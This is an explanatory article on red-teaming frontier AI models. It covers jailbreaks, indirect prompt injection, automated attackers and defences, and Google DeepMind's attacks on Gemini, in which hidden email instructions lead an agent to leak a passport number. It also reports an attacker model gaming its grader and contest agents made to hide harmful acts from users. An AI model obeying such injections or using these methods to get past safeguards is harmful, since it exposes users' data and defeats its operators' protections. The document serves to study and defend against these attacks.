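# Red-teaming of frontier AI models by their developers and by independent testers

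## What red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a real adversary does. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means trying to make a large language model do something its developer has tried to prevent. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers red-team their own models before and after release. Firms they hire, government institutes, academics and unpaid hackers also red-team them.

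The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own troops and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider would.

Red-teaming a language model has a vaguer goal than testing a computer network, where success means gaining unauthorised access. A December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, produced no agreed best practice. People used "red-teaming" both for attacks on a model's defences and for plain measurement of what a model can do. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, allows for both: structured testing for flaws that often, but not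 always, uses adversarial methods. Under either meaning, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that one team did not get through with the time and access it had.

### Early history

The practice took its present form around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022. Forty-one people took part, from fields as different as nuclear risk, education and law, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. They tested early versions of the model and versions with unfinished protections. OpenAI chose the fields and the people, and summarised the results in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and protections.

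Microsoft used its own staff to test GPT-4 while building it into its Bing search engine. More than 20 specialists probed the raw model, and later more than 50 attacked the finished chat product in weekly rounds. The second group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones, which is a good reason to test the product as well as the model inside it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that testers still mostly concentrate on the model and neglect the people and software around it.

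Governments took an interest in 2023. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15 companies signed voluntary White House commitments that called for external red-teaming, and that Britain put £100 million into a taskforce meant to have neutral third parties assess AI risks. The White House commitments are no longer current, and the administration that took office in 2025 signalled early on that it would put innovation ahead of a risk-focused approach.

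### Attacks and defences

A hypothetical restaurant chain runs a cooking assistant built on a language model and wants it to keep fifty house recipes secret. Anything that helps prevent a leak is a *safeguard*, including training that makes the model refuse, filters, monitoring of conversations, and the power to close a customer's account. One common filter is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The chain's classifier might block any answer that looks like the ingredient list for the house sauce.

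It might also block a customer's innocent question about tomatoes. Safeguards on real models have the same problem. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

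A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A customer who asks for the sauce recipe is refused, but another gets it by asking for a bedtime story in which a grandmother teaches her grandson to make the sauce. If the same story works for nearly every dish on the menu, it is a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable technique that unlocks most of a forbidden domain. Testers differ on how much counts as "most". NIST applies the word "universal" to any attack that works across a range of separate queries, a fairly low bar, so another team may consider the same attack only a partial success.

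The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an *indirect prompt injection*. Suppose someone asks the cooking assistant to compare olive oils from five web pages, and one page contains invisible instructions for any AI reading it to recommend that shop's oil. The injection works if the assistant obeys. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which means a model can mistake a sentence in a web page for a request from the user. Injections can do more harm when the target is an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the agent summarising it to send out the company's recent internal messages.

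An *adaptive attack* is tailored to the defence it faces. For example, a customer who works out that the chain's classifier looks for ingredient names might ask for the recipe with a nickname for each ingredient. Someone replaying a list of last year's tricks would miss this approach. Anthropic warns in its system card that a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

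### Why the number of tries matters

Testers usually summarize their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, that succeed. If the customer uses the bedtime story to get 10 of the 50 recipes out of the assistant, the rate is 20%. That figure means little unless the reader also knows how many times the customer could ask for each recipe.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With ten tries, it is about 10%. In general, if one try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent tries produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

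*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's score used the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the older method's used a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The team also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open model. With 50 tries each, and the model set to answer more randomly than usual, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge of success.

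Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can also overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against that model, since superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that tasks differ in how easily they give way. A 1% success rate could mean that every task gives way once in a hundred tries, or that one task in a hundred always gives way and the rest never do. In the second case, extra tries don't help the attacker.

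For this reason it helps to have both the rate per attempt and the rate per task. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat's reading of the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded.

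Another AI model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can look like differences between the systems under test. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each fail exactly half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. One remedy is to use several judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence study of three Claude models, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Using several judges doesn't help if the requests are harmless to begin with. One well-known test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined treats a request for tips on using adult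 dating apps as an attack.

### Who does the testing

In *internal testing*, the developer red-teams the model with its own staff and tools. Employees can attack unfinished versions and get a flaw fixed the same week, but they work for a company that wants to release the product.

In *invited external testing*, the developer selects outside testers, gives them access to the model and usually pays them. Some are individual experts, like the 41 who tested GPT-4. Others are specialist firms such as Gray Swan, which supplied the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test.

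Government institutes are further removed from the developer. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which often get access that ordinary customers don't have. People with ordinary accounts are the furthest removed. They don't need an invitation to test a model, and the developer may not hear of their work until they publish it.

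Many cases involve more than one of these groups. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes, report on a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan and several of these partners then built a benchmark modelled on the competition, with new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that outside contestants had found. Anthropic, which had a stake in the result, ran the benchmark on its own models and its competitors' and published the ranking in its system card, with Claude Opus 5 in first place.

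### Independence and access

Asking who controlled each part of a test is more useful than asking whether the whole test was "independent". The main parts are picking the tester, setting the scope, paying for the test, and deciding what is published. In fully *independent testing*, the developer does none of these. In most real cases, the developer does some of these but not all.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer that picks and pays its testers can pressure them for favorable treatment. One that sets the scope can exclude awkward questions, and one that controls publication can withhold bad results from the people who need them. As a cautionary example, they cite Enron, the energy company whose outside auditors failed to report years of fraud, partly because they were too close to its management.

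Money is the least clear-cut of the four. The same paper recommends that developers give testers funds and computing power, because good testing is expensive. This is consistent with its warning if the danger is that the developer decides who gets the money and on what terms. A developer could in principle avoid that by paying into a fund that somebody else runs. Scope can also narrow even when nobody restricts what testers may do. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. They argue that whoever writes the collection decides what counts as harm. A tester who uses the developer's prompts therefore also adopts the developer's idea of danger. On publication, CSET acknowledges that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details, since an account of how a system was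 tested can also help an attacker.

How much access a tester has is separate from how independent the tester is, although Anderljung and colleagues count access as part of independence because whoever grants it can veto the whole exercise. They are right about the veto, but testers often have good access and little independence, or the reverse. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts it had chosen itself. It taught them how to jailbreak its models and gave them a private interface without the usual monitoring, so they had excellent access but little independence. Three years later, several outside organisations that tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 had independence but poor access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and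 that they could not complete their evaluations.

The lowest level of access is the public product, with every safeguard running. Most real attackers work at this level, where repeated attacks may get an account closed. The developer interface, or API, lets a tester's own software send requests, which makes thousands of tries practical. It may also let testers adjust how random the answers are or see the probabilities the model assigned to each word.

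Some testers also get a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, which they need to learn how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. Anthropic, for instance, tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert political influence campaign on simulated social media. The released model refused. A version with reduced safety training scored 23.5 out of 32 on a voter-suppression scenario, but Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a good deal of human direction. Some customers can also use a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass a check.

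The last kind of access is knowledge of how the safeguards work. Security researchers call a test black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about the system, white-box if the attacker knows everything about it, including the model's internal parameters, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Testers who know more can adapt their attacks better, but they are less like an outsider with an ordinary account. Anthropic makes this point about its own adaptive tests, in which the attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and every extra attempt raises their chance of being caught. NIST, by contrast, cautions that tests may understate what someone with more time, money or luck could find.

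## What published research on attacks and defences covers

Attackers who adapt to a defence all repeat the same loop, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides into four steps: propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and update the approach. Methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the attacks.

### Families of attack

In the oldest method, a person writes a prompt, reads the reply and changes the wording. Early jailbreaks of this kind placed a forbidden request inside a role-play or a persona, according to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). The method does not necessarily require programming. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its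 red teaming contest*. Attacks on agents take more technical work to set up, and the company's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do that work.

A language model can write the attacks instead of a person. In the version that Nasr and colleagues built, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on earlier attempts, another model scores each one from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best. The scores show which failed attempts came closer to working. If attempts were marked only as successes or failures, the search would be little better than random guessing. This kind of attacker only needs to send prompts to the target model and read its replies.

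Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, attacked agents in simulated business software to test which model should diagnose failed attacks. When a separate model diagnosed each failure and wrote the next attack, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. The success rate rose to 63.2% when the target itself explained why the attack had failed, apparently because it still had access to its reasoning and everything it had seen. The rate fell to 46.2% when the target also wrote the next attack, partly because it refused much more often.

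An attacker who has the model's internal parameters can use optimisation instead. A program calculates which changes to the text would make a refusal less likely, makes some of them, and repeats. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a prompt ending of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read. These endings usually look like gibberish. This kind of optimisation works very well against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues still find it unreliable on language models, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can a pixel. Attackers also can't use it directly on Claude or Gemini, whose parameters are secret.

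The remaining family of methods trains the attacking model itself by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and so makes the behaviour that produced them more common. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. The attacker trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing the user's task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, but a varied group forced it to look for each defender's particular weakness.

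Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a Gray Swan contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had, though its makers note that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. GPT-Red also got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, after practising on a simulation.

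### Families of defence

The restaurant chain with the secret recipes could train its model on examples of attacks until the model learns to refuse or ignore them. It could also add protective wording to the prompt. For example, Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside content so that the model still follows it.

The third kind of defence is filters. Most are classifiers that detect text resembling an attack, but some use a secret test. One filter, MELON, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the content it was reading, so MELON flags an attack.

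The fourth kind limits what an agent may do. Some designs make the agent fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the plan for comparing olive oils is to open five web pages and write a table, a hidden instruction to email the customer list has no effect because the plan contains no email step, though hidden text could still skew the table. The design also works poorly for a request such as "do whatever head office asks in this email", where the right plan depends on the untrusted text.

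### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences: three based on prompting, three on training and six on filters, including two that used secret tests. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks.

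The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted injections. The team used 80 scenarios (slightly fewer for Protect AI) and allowed the automated search up to 800 tries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios where an attack succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each defence running.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
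|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

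The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a new defence tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score even if it did nothing.

The table also shows that some of the "broken" defences still gave some protection. Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it did almost nothing for Gemini. PIGuard helped both models, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also have beaten GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They wanted to learn whether a defence can be beaten at all. A company might also care about how much harder a defence makes an attack, and they acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

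The experiment excluded defences that make an agent plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. It therefore provides strong evidence against the 2025 versions of prompting, filtering and training on old attacks, but little evidence about limits on what an agent may do.

The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of model, task and defence without knowing which defences they faced, and succeeded against all 40. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of many people against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other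 two did worse than the search. GPT-Red's results nine months later suggest that automated attackers have caught up on scenarios of this sort.

### Why the defences had looked strong

The inventors of these defences had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic automated attacks on a small budget. Some had also trained their defences on similar attacks. A defence could therefore score well by recognising familiar attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had learned this lesson a decade earlier, when simple variants of known attacks kept beating defences published at leading conferences.

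Each defence also relied on an assumption that an attacker could get around. Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, on the assumption that the model has been distracted from it. The successful attacks presented the malicious step as something the task required, so the reminder did not help. Filters look for suspicious text, but many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to stop them would stop real notices too. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On the open model Llama 3.3, the search beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, by producing text that had different effects in the two runs.

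People who test their own defence know better than anyone where it is likely to be weak, but they have little reason to keep looking once the results are good. Nasr and colleagues recommend that inventors try to break their own defences by hand and release them in a form that outsiders can easily attack. Any claim of robustness should also come with details of how many tries the attacker had, what it knew and what feedback it received.

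Papers from late 2026 meet this standard to varying degrees. *MINE* (2026) tests a new filter against an attacker who knows its algorithm and settings. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on a longer set. Several older defences did much worse, and MELON blocked the attack only by discarding the text needed to answer the user's question. However, the filter's inventors also designed the attack, and a persistent outsider might find a stronger one.

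*RATION* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent's access according to risk, and shows why feedback matters to attackers. A handwritten attack tailored to the defence did worse than the benchmark's fixed attack. But attackers that could run the agent up to 200 times per task and learn from each run found ways to get past the defence.

*RAISED* (2026) gives the most candid account of an inconclusive test. Its researchers ran a published automated attacker, PISmith, against models with their defence and others. In most cases the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness, and they claim protection only against fixed attacks.

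### The 2025 competition against AI agents

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were research prototypes or add-ons. The other large experiment of 2025 tested the leading developers' models, running as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and UK AISI, describes a public contest held from 8 March to 6 April that year. UK AISI sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, and prizes totalled $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, including some not yet released. The organisers hid the models' names.

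Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow. One agent acted as a medical clerk and was not allowed to show a patient anyone else's records. Another sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and contestants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. An AI judge ruled on each entry first, and experts from the government institutes heard appeals.

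Contestants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, getting every model to commit every kind of violation they targeted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published overall rate is 12.7%, but it counts successes per user session, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, while instructions hidden in the data it read succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, at 4.2% against 36.8%.

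The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. A beginner's first ten tries would succeed much less often, because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model and passed a stricter judge.

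More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve nearly as much. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the others too. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in their later contest. The 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the benchmark attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

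That contest drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These rates are not directly comparable with the 27.1% from the 2025 contest, because the later contest counted attempts rather than sessions, and in most of its scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user.

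Models have since become more resistant to prompt injection, but it is easy to overstate how much. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the later contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, Google DeepMind's own automated attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 new scenarios when allowed up to 320 tries at each.

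### What the literature neglects

Researchers have focused mostly on collections of attack prompts and their success rates. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe a shift from handwritten prompts to large, automatically generated test sets for particular fields. Their counts are a rough guide at best, because standard image-recognition datasets appeared more often in the papers they gathered than the main red-teaming benchmarks did. This suggests that their search included much unrelated work.

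Far fewer studies attack a finished product with all its safeguards on. Kurakin and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini with its safety classifiers and external injection defences switched off. Wallace and colleagues also tested without system-level protections and say that this inflates their success rates compared with a real attacker's. Switching safeguards off is reasonable for studying the model by itself, but it leaves a customer's actual risk unknown. In one smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with its defences running, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries per scenario. Kahn reports that models in Gray Swan's public contests have their guardrails on, though contestants have permission to attack.

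Tests of agents also tend to be short. Dziemian and colleagues planted each attack at the end of a prepared transcript and gave the agent one turn to respond. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next step after it read the injection. GPT-Red could usually change a single web page, email or small group of files. An agent that works for hours might meet hostile text many times, or act on it long after reading it, and these designs would miss both. Agents that browse the web by looking at the screen have been studied even less. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists three earlier defences for web agents. Only one had been hardened by its inventors against adaptive attacks, and only against attacks in text.

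Most testing is in English, as Majumdar and colleagues complained in 2025, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that institutions in the Global North produce most of the datasets. This gap can hide weaknesses. Srivastava and colleagues cite a Chinese benchmark, JailBench, that exposed flaws English test sets had missed. One attempt to fill the gap, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), tests whether systems can detect injections in web pages in several languages. It includes a version that rewrites each failed injection and tries again. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that people who build attack collections often overlook who the user is and how harm can develop over a long conversation.

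Automatic graders are a weak point even in careful studies. Nasr and colleagues used a trained attacker that, against one of the 12 defences, learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The team checked every successful attack by hand to rule out such tricks. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the late-2025 contest on GPT-5.6 and recorded one success, which turned out to be a grading error.

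Newer tests of agents reduce this problem by checking what the agent did. Kang and colleagues inspected the state of the simulated software afterwards, and Kurakin and colleagues checked for one exact action. This works well for detecting an unauthorised email or payment, but it does not help determine whether an answer about a dangerous chemical contains enough detail to be useful, so jailbreak studies still depend on judgement.

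Replication is harder still. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the same models. Srivastava and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated runs for this reason. Kurakin and colleagues say that almost none of the published adaptive attackers can be reproduced on a new model, because most teams withhold their code or trained attackers for fear of misuse. They name Meta's Siren as the only reproducible open-source attacker, and it succeeded in just 2 of the 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. *RAISED* did get PISmith's published code to run, so the shortage may be slightly less severe, but that run yielded nothing useful either.

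The contest data is just as hard to get. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and Gray Swan gave the full set only to the two government institutes. These restrictions may be justified on security grounds, but they prevent most outside researchers from checking the results.

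### Who writes it

The developers' staff write much of the leading work. Nine of the 14 people who wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and 17 of the 31 who wrote the later contest paper worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI staff wrote all of *GPT-Red*, and Google DeepMind staff wrote all of the paper on agent swarms. Several people worked on more than one of these papers. Nasr, for example, also co-wrote *GPT-Red*.

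People in these jobs have access that outsiders lack. Nasr and colleagues based their reinforcement-learning attacks on a closed model with no safety training, which would not refuse to write attacks. GPT-Red started from one of OpenAI's best models and often had access to the probabilities that its target assigned to each word.

These researchers work for developers but have still published results that embarrass their employers. Six Google DeepMind researchers helped write the paper in which attacks got past Model Armor, which Google sells, in 90% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But outsiders see only the studies that the companies let their staff publish. The broader criticism comes mostly from elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues work at the IT company Infosys, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues at IBM and two universities, and Majumdar and colleagues at two non-profits and a start-up. None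 of their three papers reports new attacks on a frontier model.

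## Google DeepMind's automated attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has run automated attacks on successive versions of the model since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacks work and how effective they were against Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. All 14 researchers worked for Google DeepMind, so the company chose the target, paid the testers and decided what to publish. Google has since replaced both models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method still matters because much of it depends on access that only a developer has.

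The team found its first successful injections by hand. It still values manual testing, but people could not keep up with new versions or make enough attempts to account for chance.

### The test scenario

A typical test starts with an invented conversation of up to ten turns, in which the user has given Gemini a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email and hid an instruction in it to send the passport number to the attacker's address. Gemini has one tool for fetching email and another for sending it, so it can follow the instruction.

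The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the sending tool with the attacker's address and the correct passport number. An email without the number counts as a failure, and so does a reply that only contains the text of the command. A program can check these conditions exactly.

The attacker doesn't know the passport number or what else the user has said, so a useful malicious email has to work in many different conversations. For each scenario, the team wrote 2,000 prompts, each with its own conversation and its own secret. The attacking program used some of these to search for the email that extracted the secret most often. The team then tested that email on conversations that weren't used in the search, and the attack success rate is the share of them in which it extracted the secret. A rate of 80% therefore means that one fixed email steals the secret in four out of five new conversations.

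The researchers created 12 scenarios by varying three things. The secret was a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. The malicious text was either plain or in JSON, a structured data format. In half the scenarios, the attacker used a shared calendar event instead of an email, and the attack required Gemini to copy the secret into the event's description, where the attacker could read it.

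### Four automated attackers

Two of the attack methods relied on the probability Gemini assigned to the harmful command. In Actor-Critic, one AI model writes a malicious email and another suggests improvements based on that probability. Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the harmful command more likely. In early trials, Beam Search found successful attacks more efficiently than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which needs the model's internal parameters.

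The third attacker, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses only Gemini's replies. It develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. The researchers had trouble ranking failed attempts, because Gemini either leaks the secret or doesn't, so they measured edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn Gemini's reply into the exact command the attacker wants. By this measure, a reply with the right command and the wrong passport number scores better than a polite summary of the email.

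The fourth, Linear Generation, rewrites successful attacks for new situations. It can produce thousands of variants in the time the others take to find a few, so the team used it mainly to make training data.

### Gemini 2.0

Gemini 2.0 had no special protection against injections in the first round of tests. In every scenario, at least one of the first three attack methods produced an injection that worked in more than 70% of the unseen conversations. TAP came close to 100% in nearly all scenarios, usually within a few thousand queries. Developing a highly successful attack on the small Flash version cost less than $10. Password reset tokens were the hardest secret to steal, probably because Gemini had to copy about 65 characters correctly, compared with ten or fewer for the other secrets.

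Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences, one at a time. To limit the computing required, they tested only the theft of a passport number through a plain-text calendar event. Four defences changed the prompt, and four tried to detect attacks. The attackers first used texts prepared against the unprotected model, then refined their attacks against each defence.

The team compared adaptive and fixed attacks in 24 cases, one for each combination of eight defences and three attackers. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 cases. In the other eight it did worse, although it had more information. The team suspects that some defences gave the adaptive attack's search confusing feedback while leaving the model open to attacks developed elsewhere. A tester who ran only the adaptive attack would have overrated those defences, so the team recommends running both kinds.

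The most effective defence was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time against it, even after the attack was adapted to the defence. A description of injection attacks with examples, placed before the untrusted text, gave little protection. The position of these instructions in the prompt therefore seems to matter a great deal.

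The warning could stop Gemini from doing something the user wants, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. It also mentions the specific harm that the test measures, and the researchers think it may work less well against multi-step attacks.

### Retraining Gemini 2.5

The team next used successful attacks to train Gemini. They wrote a varied set of conversations involving many tools, and used the automated attackers to find texts that made Gemini misbehave. To get an example of good behaviour for each successful attack, they gave Gemini the same conversation with the warning added, and kept the reply only if it carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker. They then trained the model to give those replies without the warning.

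Using Gemini's own replies kept the training examples close to its normal behaviour, which reduced the risk of making it worse at ordinary tasks. The team also trained the model by reinforcement learning, then attacked it again. They included the email tools in the training data but not the calendar tools, to test whether the training also worked for tools it had not covered.

| Scenario (passport number, plain text) | Attacker | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
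|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, included in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, included in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, left out of training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, left out of training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, left out of training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The six success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. That average makes Gemini 2.5 look more secure than it is, because a real attacker would choose the method that works best. The best attack through email still succeeded more than half the time, and the best attack through the calendar was almost as effective as before. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on random tokens, but those in ordinary language often still worked.

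One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 was more capable, and a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. The researchers had seen large gains in capability since early 2024 without a similar gain in resistance to injections. Gemini 2.5 also differed from its predecessor in many ways besides the retraining, so the retraining may have helped more or less than the table suggests.

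The team collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had worked 92% of the time on that model but worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this simpler test alone.

Google DeepMind also combined the retrained model with the warning. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0 and 94.6% for retraining without the warning, so most of the reduction in this scenario came from the warning.

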